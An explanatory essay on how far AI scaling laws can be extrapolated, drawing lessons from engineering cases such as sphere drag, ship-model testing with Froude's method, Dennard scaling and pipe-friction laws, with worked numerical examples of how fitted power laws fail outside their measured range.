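# How far AI scaling laws can be extrapolated, judged by engineering experience

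## What a scaling law is and what extrapolating it assumes

A scaling law is a formula that gives a result as a function of size, fitted to measurements at several sizes. Naval architects have used such formulas since the 1870s to estimate a ship's resistance from tests on a hull a few metres long, and fusion researchers use them to estimate how well a reactor will hold its heat before anyone builds it. Companies that train large AI models now use them to decide how big the next model should be. Developers in all three fields must make decisions about a system 10 to 10,000 times larger than any they have measured, without being able to test it first. The target size divided by the largest measured size is the extrapolation distance, usually stated in powers of ten.

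An AI model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model is trained on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For an ordinary language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured in nats or bits. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

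### Power laws and log-log plots

Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so when both axes are logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent b.

| Size x | Result y | log₁₀ x | log₁₀ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 1.903 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 1.602 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 1.301 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 1.000 |
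| 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0.699 |

Each tenfold increase in size halves the result, which lowers log y by 0.301. The exponent b is therefore −0.301.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the law as L − L∞ = A·X^(−α), where X is the resource (parameters, tokens or compute) and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become. They work out that halving the error, L − L∞, takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. That is a factor of ten for the table, and it would be about a million for α = 0.05. They also point out that the straight line, with its single exponent, covers only a middle range of data. With very little data a model can do no better than a best guess, so the loss sits on a plateau, and with a great deal of data the loss flattens out towards L∞.

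### Dimensional analysis and the drag on a sphere

A line fitted to five points only describes those points unless there is some reason to expect it to hold at other sizes. Engineers get part of that reason from dimensional analysis. A complete physical relation must hold whatever units are used, whether feet or metres. The Buckingham pi theorem shows that a relation among p quantities, whose units involve r independent ones, therefore reduces to a relation among p − r dimensionless numbers, which are combinations of the quantities in which the units cancel. The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, who published a paper on it in 1914, though MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* lists earlier versions by A. Vaschy in 1892 and D. Riabouchinsky in 1911.

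Take the drag force F on a smooth sphere in a steady stream. It should depend on the sphere's diameter d, the speed V of the stream, and the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ. That makes five quantities, and their units involve only mass, length and time, so 5 − 3 = 2 dimensionless numbers are enough. To find them, use ρ, V and d as building blocks:

- Force has the units kg·m/s², and so does ρV²d². The ratio F/(ρV²d²) is therefore a pure number.
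- Viscosity has the units kg/(m·s), and so does ρVd. The ratio ρVd/μ is a pure number too: the Reynolds number, Re, which compares inertial with viscous forces.

Engineers conventionally divide the force by ½ρV² times the frontal area, πd²/4, and call the result the drag coefficient, C_D. This differs from the force ratio only by a constant factor, so the theorem gives C_D = f(Re). Testing every combination of ten values of each of the four original variables would take 10,000 tests, while testing ten values of Re takes only ten.

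The textbook chapter *Dimensional Analysis and Similarity* plots measured drag for spheres and long cylinders in liquids and gases, with diameters from several metres to less than a millimetre. The points for each shape fall on one curve, as the theorem predicts. But the chapter calls the curves "entirely experimental", and hardly any theory yields the function f outside very slow flow. The theorem gives the variables but not the shape of the function, including its exponents. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff, 2024) makes the same point about the power laws for friction in pipes. People fit the shape to data, so they know it only over the range they tested.

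How much that matters depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Cimbala's Penn State lecture notes, *Sphere Drag*, give five formulas for a sphere's drag coefficient, each for a different range of Reynolds number (Re). For Re below 0.1, the coefficient is 24/Re, a power law with exponent −1. Extrapolating that formula to Re = 10,000 gives a coefficient of 0.0024, but the measured value is about 0.4, more than 150 times higher.

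A similar mistake is more tempting at higher Re. The coefficient hardly changes between Re of about 1,000 and 200,000, but at 400,000 it is slightly below 0.1. An experimenter with data over only the flat range, which spans more than two powers of ten, would reasonably expect the coefficient to stay between 0.4 and 0.5. That forecast is more than four times too high at an extrapolation distance of two, and the data from the flat range give no sign of the drop. *Drag on Spheres* (Cimbala, 2012) explains that the thin layer of fluid next to the surface, smooth at lower Re, becomes turbulent, stays attached further round the back of the sphere and leaves a much narrower wake. Engineers use the word "regime" for a range in which one mechanism dominates and one formula holds, and the drop occurs as the sphere leaves one regime for another. The example specified a smooth sphere because roughness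 changes the Re at which this happens; the dimples on a golf ball cause the drop at a lower Re.

### Similarity, scale effects and hidden variables

Engineers can predict a full-size object's coefficient from a model without knowing f. They call the two similar if they have the same shape and the same values of all the dimensionless numbers that matter, and similar objects have the same coefficient whatever f is. For example, a 10-centimetre sphere in a wind of 50 metres per second has the same Reynolds number as a one-metre sphere in a wind of 5 metres per second, so the C_D measured on the small sphere also applies to the large one. The extrapolation distance is a factor of ten in diameter and one in Re, the variable that determines C_D, so the prediction requires no extrapolation in Re.

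This gets harder as the model shrinks. A 1-centimetre sphere would need a speed of 500 metres per second, which is faster than sound, and the compression of the air would then affect the drag. NASA's *Drag of a Sphere* therefore lists both the Reynolds number and the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) among the things an experimenter has to match. If one of these numbers does not match, the scaled-up model result differs from the full-size result, and the difference is called a scale effect. Heller (2011), in *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models*, shows the spillway of the Gebidem Dam in Switzerland next to its 1:30 model. The two jets of water take in air quite differently because surface tension is relatively stronger in the model. Such a model can reproduce the discharge accurately but not the air intake, so Heller wants a separate judgement for each measured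 quantity. He adds that scale effects grow with the scale ratio within a given study, but that the ratio alone does not determine whether they are negligible.

All of this depends on listing the right quantities at the start. A longer text on dimensional analysis from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the mark that a dyed elastic ball leaves on a wall. If the analyst forgets the ball's stiffness, the mathematics yields a mark whose width, as a fraction of the ball's diameter, is the same at every speed. That result is obviously wrong, but other omissions are harder to notice. A hidden variable is a quantity that affects the result but is missing from the formula, often because it varied little or mattered little in the data. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) contains a good example. Its software, a language model equipped with numerical tools, searched 483 simulations of a generator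 in which a conducting fluid flows through a magnetic field. In the best formula, the field strength had an exponent of about −0.005, so the software dropped it. That simplification was sound over the sampled range, but the resulting formula could not account for the effect of a much stronger field.

### The error bars on a straight-line forecast

Statisticians have a formula for the uncertainty of a forecast from a fitted line. If n measurements scatter about the line with variance σ², then the variance of a new measurement about its forecast at the point x* is

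σ² [1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx]

where x̄ is the mean of the measured x values and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new measurement itself and 1/n for doubt about the line's height. The last term comes from doubt about the slope, and it grows with distance from the middle of the data.

For the five sizes in the table above, with x as the logarithm of size, x runs from 0 to 4, so x̄ = 2 and Sxx = 10. Suppose the estimated scatter σ is 0.02 in log y, about 5 per cent in y. One power of ten past the data, at x* = 5, the bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 and the standard error is 0.029. Three powers of ten past, at x* = 7, the bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 3.7 and the standard error is 0.038. With only five points, a 95 per cent interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, so the forecast should be good to within a factor of 1.24 at one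 power of ten and 1.33 at three, which means that going a hundred times further widens the interval only slightly.

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* lists conditions for using the prediction interval formula, including that the relation is linear and that x* lies within the scope of the model, meaning the range of the data. Extrapolation goes outside that range by definition, and the data can't show whether the relation is still linear there. The interval accounts for error in estimating the line, but not for error from using a straight line where the true relation curves.

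Suppose, for example, that the result has a floor of 0.5, so that the true law is y = 80·x^(−0.301) + 0.5. The five measurements would then lie near 80.5, 40.5, 20.5, 10.5 and 5.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those values has a slope of −0.292 and comes within 0.007 of each one. That is a third of the scatter, so nobody would see the bend.

| Size | Forecast from the line | 95 per cent interval | True value |
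|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.96 | 1.1 |

The forecast at 100,000 succeeds, which would encourage the developer to trust the forecast at 10,000,000, which fails. A hold-out test, which fits the formula to the smaller sizes and checks it against larger ones already measured, would also miss the coming failure. A line through the four smallest sizes forecasts 5.3 at the fifth, where the true value is 5.5, and that gap is within the scatter. Zhao and Ren sensibly recommend such tests for AI losses, because the tests catch bends that have already begun. Zhao and Ren also draw a forecast band that widens with distance, and they state that it depends on the floor and the power law being right.

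Real extrapolations can fail much sooner. In Penn State's *Extrapolation*, researchers counted bacterial colonies on plates with up to 5.80 millilitres of urine, fitted a rising line, and forecast 34.8 colonies at 11.60 millilitres. They then measured about 15.1 colonies at that volume.

### A bridge, a chip and a missing list

In a 2025 essay, the applied mathematician Nathan Garland asked how far AI scaling laws can be extrapolated and compared them with scaling laws in engineering. His examples include the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the shrinking of computer chips, which went wrong for different reasons.

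Designers of suspension bridges in the 1930s relied on deflection theory, a way of calculating how cables and deck share a load, which justified ever lighter and narrower decks. Leon Moisseiff took this further than anyone had before at Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State. The deck was 8 feet deep, 1/350 of the main span, and its width was 1/72 of the span. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, it began to twist and then fell. The federal board of inquiry, whose conclusions STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints, found the bridge well designed against all the static forces that engineers usually considered. Its designers had not realised that wind forces known to have wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges would affect one this large. They had extrapolated in flexibility more than in length, and the hidden variable was the wind's power to make a deck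 heave and twist, which had hardly mattered in stiffer bridges. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state's transportation department (WSDOT), reports that there had been many such failures in the nineteenth century, the last major one in 1889, and that the profession had forgotten them. Experts still argue over the exact mechanism. Deflection theory remains in use, with aerodynamic analysis added.

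With chips, the variable was known from the start. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out how to shrink a transistor by dividing every dimension and the voltage by the same factor k. Each switching operation then takes 1/k³ of the energy, because capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k². On the same area, k² times as many transistors fit and each switches k times as often, so power per unit of area stays constant. Chipmakers relied on this for some 30 years. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), it ended at two limits: voltage was hard to bring below 1 volt, and the gate's insulating layer leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Clock speeds stopped rising in 2007.

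Dennard had noted one cause of the problem in the original paper. How sharply a transistor turns off depends on the thermal voltage, which is set by temperature (about 0.026 volts in a warm room) and does not shrink with the transistor. The scaling rule lowered the operating voltage at every step, so the ratio of operating voltage to thermal voltage, a dimensionless number, also fell, and successive generations of chips were never fully similar. An engineer could work out in advance which term would break the rule, but not the year it would happen.

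AI forecasters are in a worse position than the chip designers, and the comparison with engineering fails here. Dimensional analysis starts from a complete list of the quantities that determine the result. For a sphere in a stream, that list follows from the equations of fluid motion. There is no agreed list for the abilities of an AI system. It would include parameters, tokens and compute, and presumably the make-up of the training text, the design of the network and the training method, but nobody knows what else belongs on it, or in what units to measure the quality of a body of text. Without the list, no one can form the dimensionless numbers needed to establish that a small model's abilities are similar to a large one's in the way that a small sphere's drag can be. The software of Cheng and colleagues does not solve this problem, since it starts from physical quantities with known units.

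When the equations for a phenomenon are unknown, the MIT text recommends starting with an educated guess and using trial and error to find variables that make all the data fall on one curve. AI researchers are in roughly that position, and they can only plot data from models smaller than the one they are deciding whether to build.

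## Ship hulls and hydraulic models: extrapolating when similarity is incomplete

A ship's resistance in water comes mainly from making waves and from friction along its hull. The waves depend on the balance between inertia and gravity, so a model makes the same waves as the ship, in miniature, if the two have the same Froude number, V/√(gL), where V is speed, L is length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction depends on the Reynolds number, which in a given liquid is proportional to speed times length. A fully similar model would have to match the ship on both numbers.

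A ship model tested in water can't match both the Froude number and the Reynolds number of the full-size ship. Suppose the ship is 100 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second, and a 1:25 model is 4 metres long. Equal Froude numbers require speed to fall with the square root of length, so the model should move at one fifth of the ship's speed, or 2 metres per second. Since the model is also 25 times shorter, its Reynolds number is 125 times too small. Equal Reynolds numbers would require 250 metres per second, and the waves would look nothing like the ship's. Heller mentions two ways to match both numbers in principle, using a liquid of much lower viscosity or using a centrifuge to strengthen gravity. At 1:25, the liquid would have to be 125 times less viscous than water, or the centrifuge would have to produce more than 15,000 times normal gravity.

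Ship designers therefore match the Froude number and extrapolate in Reynolds number.

### Froude's method

Molland and Wilson, in *The Development of Hydrodynamics*, describe how little anyone understood about ship resistance in the early 1860s, when builders often installed the wrong engine power. The English engineer William Froude began testing models in 1870. He proposed splitting the resistance into two parts and scaling each by its own rule. In its modern form the method has five steps:

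1. Tow the model at the ship's Froude number and measure the total resistance. Divide it by ½ρV²S, where ρ is the water's density and S the wetted area of the hull, to get the total coefficient, C_T.
2. Calculate the friction coefficient, C_F, of a flat plate at the model's Reynolds number.
3. Subtract C_F from C_T. The remainder, called the residuary coefficient, is mostly due to waves.
4. Use the same residuary coefficient for the ship, since its Froude number is the same.
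5. Calculate C_F at the ship's Reynolds number and add it.

For the friction, most towing tanks use a formula that the International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC) adopted in 1957:

C_F = 0.075 / (log₁₀ Re − 2)²

Suppose the model runs at a Reynolds number of 10⁷ and the ship at 3 × 10⁸, which corresponds to a scale of about 1:10. The base-10 logarithm of the Reynolds number is 7 for the model, so C_F = 0.075/25 = 0.00300. It is 8.477 for the ship, so C_F = 0.075/41.95 = 0.00179. If the model's measured total resistance coefficient is 0.00450, the calculation is as follows.

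| | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds number | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Friction coefficient | 0.00300 | 0.00179 |
| Residuary coefficient | 0.00150 | 0.00150 |
| Total coefficient | 0.00450 | 0.00329 |

An engineer who simply applied the model's total coefficient to the ship would overestimate the resistance by 37 per cent.

The method assumes that a hull has the same friction as a flat plate of equal length and area, and that the residuary coefficient does not change with size. Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2019), in *A geosim analysis of ship resistance decomposition and scale effects*, note that the second assumption is known to be wrong. Part of the residuary resistance comes from viscous flow around the curved hull, so its coefficient varies with Reynolds number. In 1954 Hughes, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, proposed multiplying the plate friction by a form factor, 1 +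 k, that depends on the hull's shape. Course notes from Istanbul Technical University describe finding k by towing the model so slowly that it makes hardly any waves and comparing its resistance with that of the plate.

How the measured resistance is divided affects the forecast. With k = 0.15 in the example above, viscous resistance accounts for 0.00345 of the model's total and waves for only 0.00105. The same measurement then gives a forecast for the ship of 0.00311 instead of 0.00329, more than 5 per cent lower.

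### Froude's planks and the *Greyhound*

Froude had no formula for friction, so he measured it by towing planks. *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments* (printed in 1874) gives his results for surfaces up to 50 feet long, covered with varnish, paraffin wax, tinfoil, calico or sand. At 10 feet per second, the average resistance of a varnished plank was 0.41 pounds per square foot at a length of 2 feet, 0.278 at 20 feet and 0.250 at 50 feet. Longer planks have less friction per square foot because the front of the plank drags water along, so the rear moves through water that is already moving in the same direction.

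Froude's longest plank was 50 feet, but ships of the time were commonly 300 feet long. He admitted that the law behind the decline in friction along the plank "has yet to be discovered", so he set limits instead. At one limit, the friction on each foot beyond 50 would keep falling at the same rate, and at the other it would stop falling. The truth had to lie somewhere between, and he thought it would make no great difference which limit he assumed.

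Froude's own figures give a wider range than that suggests. If the resistance per square foot stops falling at 50 feet, the average for a varnished surface 300 feet long is 0.230 pounds per square foot. If it keeps falling as fast as it did between the 20th and the 50th foot, the average is about 0.18. By the ITTC formula of 1957, the average falls by 23 per cent between lengths of 50 and 300 feet at this speed, which would put it at about 0.19 for the longer surface, within his limits. The limits were sound because he had a physical reason for each of them and did not rely on a fitted curve.

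People doubted Froude's method at first. To test it, he had HMS *Greyhound* towed from an outrigger on a larger vessel in the 1870s, and Molland and Wilson report substantial agreement with the model predictions. Lopes, Eslamdoost and colleagues (2025) report in *Resistance prediction using CFD at model- and full-scale and comparison with measurements* that the discrepancies were attributed to the roughened state of the hull. This explanation is plausible, since calico had almost twice the friction of varnish on the 50-foot planks. But a roughness correction chosen after the trial can hide an error in the friction law.

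### Errors in the friction law

Towing tanks soon spread, and some of their designers tried to shorten the extrapolation. A 1907 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes the American navy's tank in Washington, which used 20-foot models, while smaller foreign tanks used 12-foot ones. For a 480-foot ship, the longer models cut the gap in Reynolds number from a factor of about 250 to about 120. They also had several times the resistance, which made the resistance easier to measure accurately.

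Meanwhile, ships grew longer and faster, so the friction law had to be extrapolated further beyond the plank tests. Molland and Wilson write that by the 1950s this was causing significant errors in predicted power, particularly with Froude's coefficients. Because those coefficients were not expressed in terms of Reynolds number, it was hard to tell what kind of flow each one represented.

In 1937 Lackenby replotted Froude's data against Reynolds number and found that some of the flow had been laminar (moving in smooth layers) or in transition to turbulence. Laminar flow causes much less friction than the turbulent flow along nearly all of a ship's hull. This probably explains why tinfoil had 27 per cent less resistance than varnish on a 2-foot plank but only 2 per cent less on a 50-foot one, a result that had puzzled Froude. The flow along the short, very smooth plank was presumably laminar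 or in transition.

Laminar flow on a model is dangerous because of the subtraction in step 3. Suppose, in the example above, patches of laminar flow lower the model's true friction from 0.0030 to 0.0025. The measured total is then 0.0040. An engineer who doesn't know about the patches still subtracts 0.0030 and gets a residuary coefficient of 0.0010 instead of 0.0015. The forecast for the ship is then 15 per cent too low, and the engineer can't detect the error from the measurement. Tests by Allan and Conn in the late 1940s confirmed that models did have laminar flow. Since about that time, tank operators have used devices such as wires or studs near the bow to make the flow over their models turbulent.

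### Telfer's families of models

In 1927 Telfer proposed testing the extrapolation by towing a family of models of the same shape but different sizes, which he called geosims. At a given Froude number they should all have the same wave-making coefficient, so any difference between their total resistance coefficients must come from viscosity. Plotting the total coefficients against Reynolds number shows how fast they fall with size for that hull, and the engineer can extend the trend to the ship without using a plate formula or splitting resistance into components. The engineer can also check the trend by fitting it to the smaller models and predicting the result for the largest.

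Molland and Wilson consider the method scientifically sound but too expensive for routine commercial work. It also leaves the extrapolation from the largest model to the ship untested. Heller recommends such a series, with at least three models, for hydraulic work generally, but warns that scale effects may affect even the largest model.

*Telfer's Geosim method revisited by CFD* describes a cheaper version that replaces the towing tank with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of a flow by computer. A container ship was simulated at three model scales and at full size. The standard ITTC extrapolation from the simulated models differed from the full-size simulation by about 5 per cent, and Telfer's method came closer. Because the models and the ship came from the same kind of simulation, this is a fair test of the two extrapolation rules, but it would not reveal an error common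 to all the simulations.

### The *Lucy Ashton*

A real ship makes a better test, but its resistance is hard to measure because a working propeller changes the flow around the stern and a towing vessel disturbs the water. In 1950 the British Ship Research Association avoided both problems by driving an old steamer with jet engines, which produced thrust without disturbing the water. IMarEST's *1888 paddle steamer, Lucy Ashton, brought back to life* recounts how engineers mounted four Rolls-Royce Derwents over the ship's sides, where the paddle wheels had been.

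The *Lucy Ashton* was 58.1 metres long, 6.4 metres wide and displaced about 396 tonnes. The engineers cleaned her hull and ran her at a range of speeds with four surface finishes. They also built six models at scales from 1:6.4 to 1:21.2, so the largest was about 9 metres long and the smallest less than 3. At a Froude number of 0.17, the models' Reynolds numbers ranged from 1.9 million to 12 million and the ship's was 210 million. Extrapolating to the ship therefore meant increasing the Reynolds number by a factor of about 17 from the largest model and 110 from the smallest.

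The data were forgotten until 2020. Lopes and colleagues have since compared them with 82 simulations of the ship and its models. The simulations support Froude on the waves. At equal Froude numbers, the wave heights along the hull fell almost on one line at every model scale, except near the stern and close to the hull's surface.

They also applied the ITTC's 1978 procedure, the standard method today, to the model measurements. It uses a form factor, then adds allowances for hull roughness, air resistance and the difference that usually remains between models and ships.

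| Forecast from the model measurements | Compared with the measured ship |
|---|---|
| With roughness and air allowances | about 32 per cent too high |
| Without them | 3.9 per cent too low |

The 3.9 per cent gap is small, but Lopes and colleagues call the comparison inadequate. Without the allowances, the forecast is for a perfectly smooth hull, and the *Lucy Ashton* was not smooth. The original investigators estimated that her surface was equivalent to a coating of sand grains 58 to 98 micrometres across, depending on the finish. A correct smooth-hull forecast should fall short of the measurement by the resistance this roughness added, and nobody knows that amount independently. If the roughness added 10 per cent to the smooth hull's resistance, a correct forecast would be about 9 per cent below the measured value, and a forecast only 3.9 per cent below it would be almost 6 per cent too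 high.

The 32 per cent error comes largely from the allowances. They add about 0.00068 to the coefficient, which is more than a third of the smooth-hull friction of 0.00188 that the ITTC formula gives at this Reynolds number. The investigators in the 1950s had already corrected their measurements for air resistance, which may account for a little of the excess. The more important reason is probably that such allowances are based on experience with other ships, and may not suit a small, slender steamer from 1888 with a freshly cleaned hull.

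Lopes and colleagues also found that the form factor derived from the towing tests varied widely from one model to another and depended on how many data points they used. The forecast for the ship therefore depended on which model they started from. Simulation gave a nearly constant form factor.

Simulating the full-size ship without extrapolation worked better in one respect. The simulation gave too little resistance when the hull was smooth and held level, but it matched the measurements at the one Froude number tried when the hull had a roughness of 58 micrometres and was free to rise and tilt. The same software also gave too little resistance for the models, where roughness is an unlikely cause, and Lopes and colleagues did not find out why. Until this is explained, the agreement at full size could partly be luck.

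According to the 2022 review *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics*, naval architects found many problems with extrapolation procedures almost as soon as anyone proposed them, but kept using them because they had no alternative. They could keep doing so because they continued to build ships and could adjust their allowances to the results. That experience helps most when the next ship is similar to earlier ones.

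### How small a model may be

Engineers who design dams, harbours and spillways also match the Froude number and accept a Reynolds number that is too low. Heller sorts their methods for handling the resulting scale effects into avoidance, compensation and correction.

To avoid a scale effect, an engineer makes the model large enough or changes the fluid, for example by adding alcohol to the water to weaken its surface tension. Compensation means deliberately giving up exact similarity of shape. A small channel has too much friction, so its builder may make the walls smoother than true scale would require, and a river model may be deeper in proportion than the river. Roughening a ship model to make the flow turbulent is also a form of compensation. Correction means leaving the model as it is and calculating the error afterwards, which requires a reliable formula. Froude's treatment of friction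 is an example of correction.

To avoid scale effects, engineers need to know how large a model must be. Heller lists limiting criteria for some twenty kinds of flow, many of them from experiments at several scales. To study the waves that landslides make when they fall into lakes, Heller, Hager and Minor modelled the same slides in water 40, 20 and 10 centimetres deep, with everything else in proportion. The main wave at 20 centimetres matched the one at 40, but at 10 centimetres it was too small. From seven such series, they concluded that the error in the maximum wave height stays below 2 per cent if the Reynolds number is at least 300,000 and the Weber number, which compares inertia with surface tension, is at least 5,000. In an ordinary laboratory, that requires water at least 20 centimetres deep.

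A model close to these limits can reproduce an event at a much larger scale. In 1958 a landslide in Lituya Bay, Alaska, sent water up the opposite shore to a height of 524 metres, destroying the forest there. Fritz, Hager and Minor reproduced that height satisfactorily in a 1:675 scale model with water 18 centimetres deep.

The criteria help only if the list of relevant forces is complete, and stiffness can be overlooked. A model made of the same material as the real structure is too stiff by the scale factor, so a 1:50 model bends 50 times less readily than it should. Heller writes that incorrect scaling of stiffness was partly responsible for the failure of the breakwater at Sines, in Portugal.

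The direction of the error is often predictable. Viscosity and surface tension tend to damp the motion in a small model, so its waves are usually too low, which is an unsafe error when designing a sea wall.

### Flows that stop depending on Reynolds number

Heller's *Self-similarity and Reynolds number invariance in Froude modelling* (2016) explains why the Reynolds number no longer matters beyond a certain size. In a strongly turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity turns their motion into heat. The large eddies determine how much energy passes to the smaller ones. Raising the Reynolds number lets even smaller eddies form but hardly changes the large-scale flow. Many measured quantities therefore level off above some threshold, and engineers call this Reynolds-number invariance. Friction in rough pipes is a familiar example.

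Teixeira and Rauen compared models of drinking-water disinfection tanks at scales of 1:16, 1:24 and 1:50 with one at 1:8, measuring how long a salt tracer took to pass through. The results did not depend on scale in a tank with turbulent, well-mixed flow, but in a tank where the water moved through in an orderly way and much of the flow was laminar or in transition, the discrepancy from the 1:8 model grew as the models shrank, reaching about 20 per cent at 1:50.

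Sometimes researchers discover the threshold only after years of work below it. Parsons and García studied the front of a gravity current, a heavy fluid spreading under a lighter one, as when cold air flows out of a thunderstorm. Mixing at the front followed a single pattern at Reynolds numbers above 1,000. Many earlier laboratory studies were done below that threshold, where viscosity suppresses the mixing, so their results did not carry over to larger currents.

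Invariance justifies an extrapolation much better than a good fit does, because it explains why the result should stay the same. A level stretch in the data doesn't establish invariance alone, as the drag on a smooth sphere shows. Bachant and Wosnik towed a one-metre-wide turbine through a tank and found that its power coefficient levelled off at a Reynolds number of about 800,000. Their tests stopped at 1.3 million, while full-size tidal turbines operate at around 10 million. The physics suggests that the coefficient stays level, but the guidelines for such turbines still strongly recommend testing at several scales.

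Invariance in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another, either. Where fast, shallow water jumps to a deeper, slower flow below a dam, a Froude model approximately reproduces the energy loss. But like the model of the Gebidem spillway, it contains the wrong amount of air, which Heller points out could affect the energy loss.

This is little help to ship designers, because the friction coefficient of a smooth hull never levels off. The ITTC formula gives 0.0030 at a Reynolds number of 10⁷, 0.0021 at 10⁸ and 0.0015 at 10⁹, so designers still have to calculate the ship's friction from a formula, however large their model is.

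## Friction in pipes: a power law that fitted well and then failed

Pipe designers, like ship designers, have to calculate friction from a formula, but they had a much better chance of finding a good one. A long straight pipe has a simple shape and makes no waves, so experimenters can measure the pressure lost to friction directly. They have done so over a more than 10,000-fold range of Reynolds numbers.

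Engineers express the loss as a friction factor, λ, which is the pressure drop over a length of one pipe diameter divided by ½ρU², where ρ is the fluid's density and U is its average speed. If the wall is smooth, the pressure drop depends only on U, ρ, the diameter D and the fluid's viscosity. As with the sphere, dimensional analysis then shows that λ depends only on the Reynolds number, so only the shape of one curve is unknown. According to Rott (1990), Blasius was the first to devote a whole work to finding such a function from experiments.

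### The end of laminar flow

For laminar flow, the friction factor λ can be derived from the equations of motion without fitting any data. They give a pressure drop of 32μU/D² per metre, and multiplying this by D and dividing by ½ρU² gives λ = 64/Re.

Water flowing at 1 metre per second through a 10-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 100,000. The laminar formula gives a friction factor λ of 0.00064, or a pressure drop of 3.2 pascals per metre. In practice the flow is turbulent, λ is about 0.018 and the drop is 90 pascals per metre, 28 times as much. Yet this Reynolds number is only 50 times 2,000, up to which the formula works. An engineer could have measured laminar friction at every Reynolds number from 10 to 2,000, found the formula correct each time, and seen no sign of the change that usually comes between 2,000 and 4,000.

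The formula still describes a possible flow at Re = 100,000. Laminar flow is stable against infinitesimal disturbances up to a Reynolds number of at least 10 million, so only a disturbance of finite size can make it turbulent (Avila, Barkley and Hof, *Transition to Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, 2023). The flow becomes more sensitive to disturbances as the Reynolds number rises. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds raised the onset of turbulence from about 2,000 to 13,000 by reducing disturbances at the inlet, and Pfenninger later kept a flow laminar up to 100,100 (*Persistent Laminar Flow at Reynolds Numbers Exceeding 100,000*, 2022). Even the flow in two identical pipes can differ at different latitudes, because at high Reynolds numbers the very small force due to the Earth's rotation can greatly distort it.

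The level of disturbance is therefore a hidden variable. It has no lasting effect on friction at low Reynolds numbers, but at a Reynolds number of 100,000 it can change friction by a factor of 28.

Reynolds proposed a different kind of experiment that could have revealed the danger, which was to let highly disturbed water into a long pipe and check whether it was still turbulent far downstream. Experimenters have since detected short-lived patches of turbulence, called puffs, at Reynolds numbers as low as 1,500. In 2011 Kerstin Avila and colleagues compared how long puffs take to die out with how long they take to split in two. *Method to measure efficiently rare fluctuations of turbulence intensity for turbulent-laminar transitions* (2017) gives the resulting threshold for lasting turbulence as about 2,040. Friction measurements from undisturbed laminar flow could not have yielded this threshold,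 however many were taken.

### Blasius's law and Prandtl's law

For turbulent flow, Blasius fitted a power law in 1913:

λ = 0.3164 / Re^0.25

Ludwig Prandtl's formula of the early 1930s came from an argument about how the speed of the fluid varies across the pipe. Close to the wall, the speed depends on viscosity but not on the width of the pipe. Near the centre, the shape of the velocity profile depends on the width but not on viscosity. If the Reynolds number is high enough, there is a layer in between where neither matters. The only length left in that layer is the distance y from the wall, so the speed must increase at a rate proportional to 1/y, which makes it a logarithmic function of y. Averaging over the pipe gives

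1/√λ = C₁ log₁₀(Re√λ) + C₂

The constants come from measurements, not from the argument. *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow* (McKeon, Zagarola and Smits, 2005) reports that Prandtl used C₁ = 2.0 and C₂ = −0.8, fitted to Johann Nikuradse's measurements at Reynolds numbers from 3,100 to 3.2 million. Since λ appears on both sides, engineers solve the formula by trial and error.

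| Reynolds number | λ, Blasius | λ, Prandtl | Blasius compared with Prandtl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.0316 | 0.0309 | 2 per cent higher |
| 10⁵ | 0.0178 | 0.0180 | 1 per cent lower |
| 10⁶ | 0.0100 | 0.0116 | 14 per cent lower |
| 3.5 × 10⁷ | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 40 per cent lower |

Between Reynolds numbers of 3,000 and 100,000, the two formulas differ by at most 3 per cent. McKeon and colleagues took a few measurements below 100,000, accurate to 1.1 per cent, and all of them were within 1.4 per cent of both formulas.

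Better data would not have helped a forecaster. *Friction scaling and the onset of large scale motions in pipe flow* (Hof, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports laboratory experiments and detailed simulations in which friction matches Blasius's law precisely for one and a half powers of ten above Re = 3,000, but departs considerably from the logarithmic formula. A researcher with only those data would rightly conclude that Blasius's law fitted better, then underestimate friction at Re = 35 million by about 40 per cent. Goodness of fit within a narrow range is not enough to choose between formulas that diverge outside it, and here the formula that fits better extrapolates worse.

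The table is a little unfair to Blasius, because Prandtl's constants came from data that extended to 3.2 million. A fairer comparison fits both formulas only to the friction at 10⁴ and 10⁵, where Blasius's values are accurate. The logarithmic formula then has C₁ = 2.14 and C₂ = −1.34, and extrapolating it by a factor of 350, to 3.5 × 10⁷, gives λ = 0.0064. The formula that McKeon and colleagues fitted to much later data gives 0.0070, so the logarithmic extrapolation is 8 per cent too low and the power law is 41 per cent too low.

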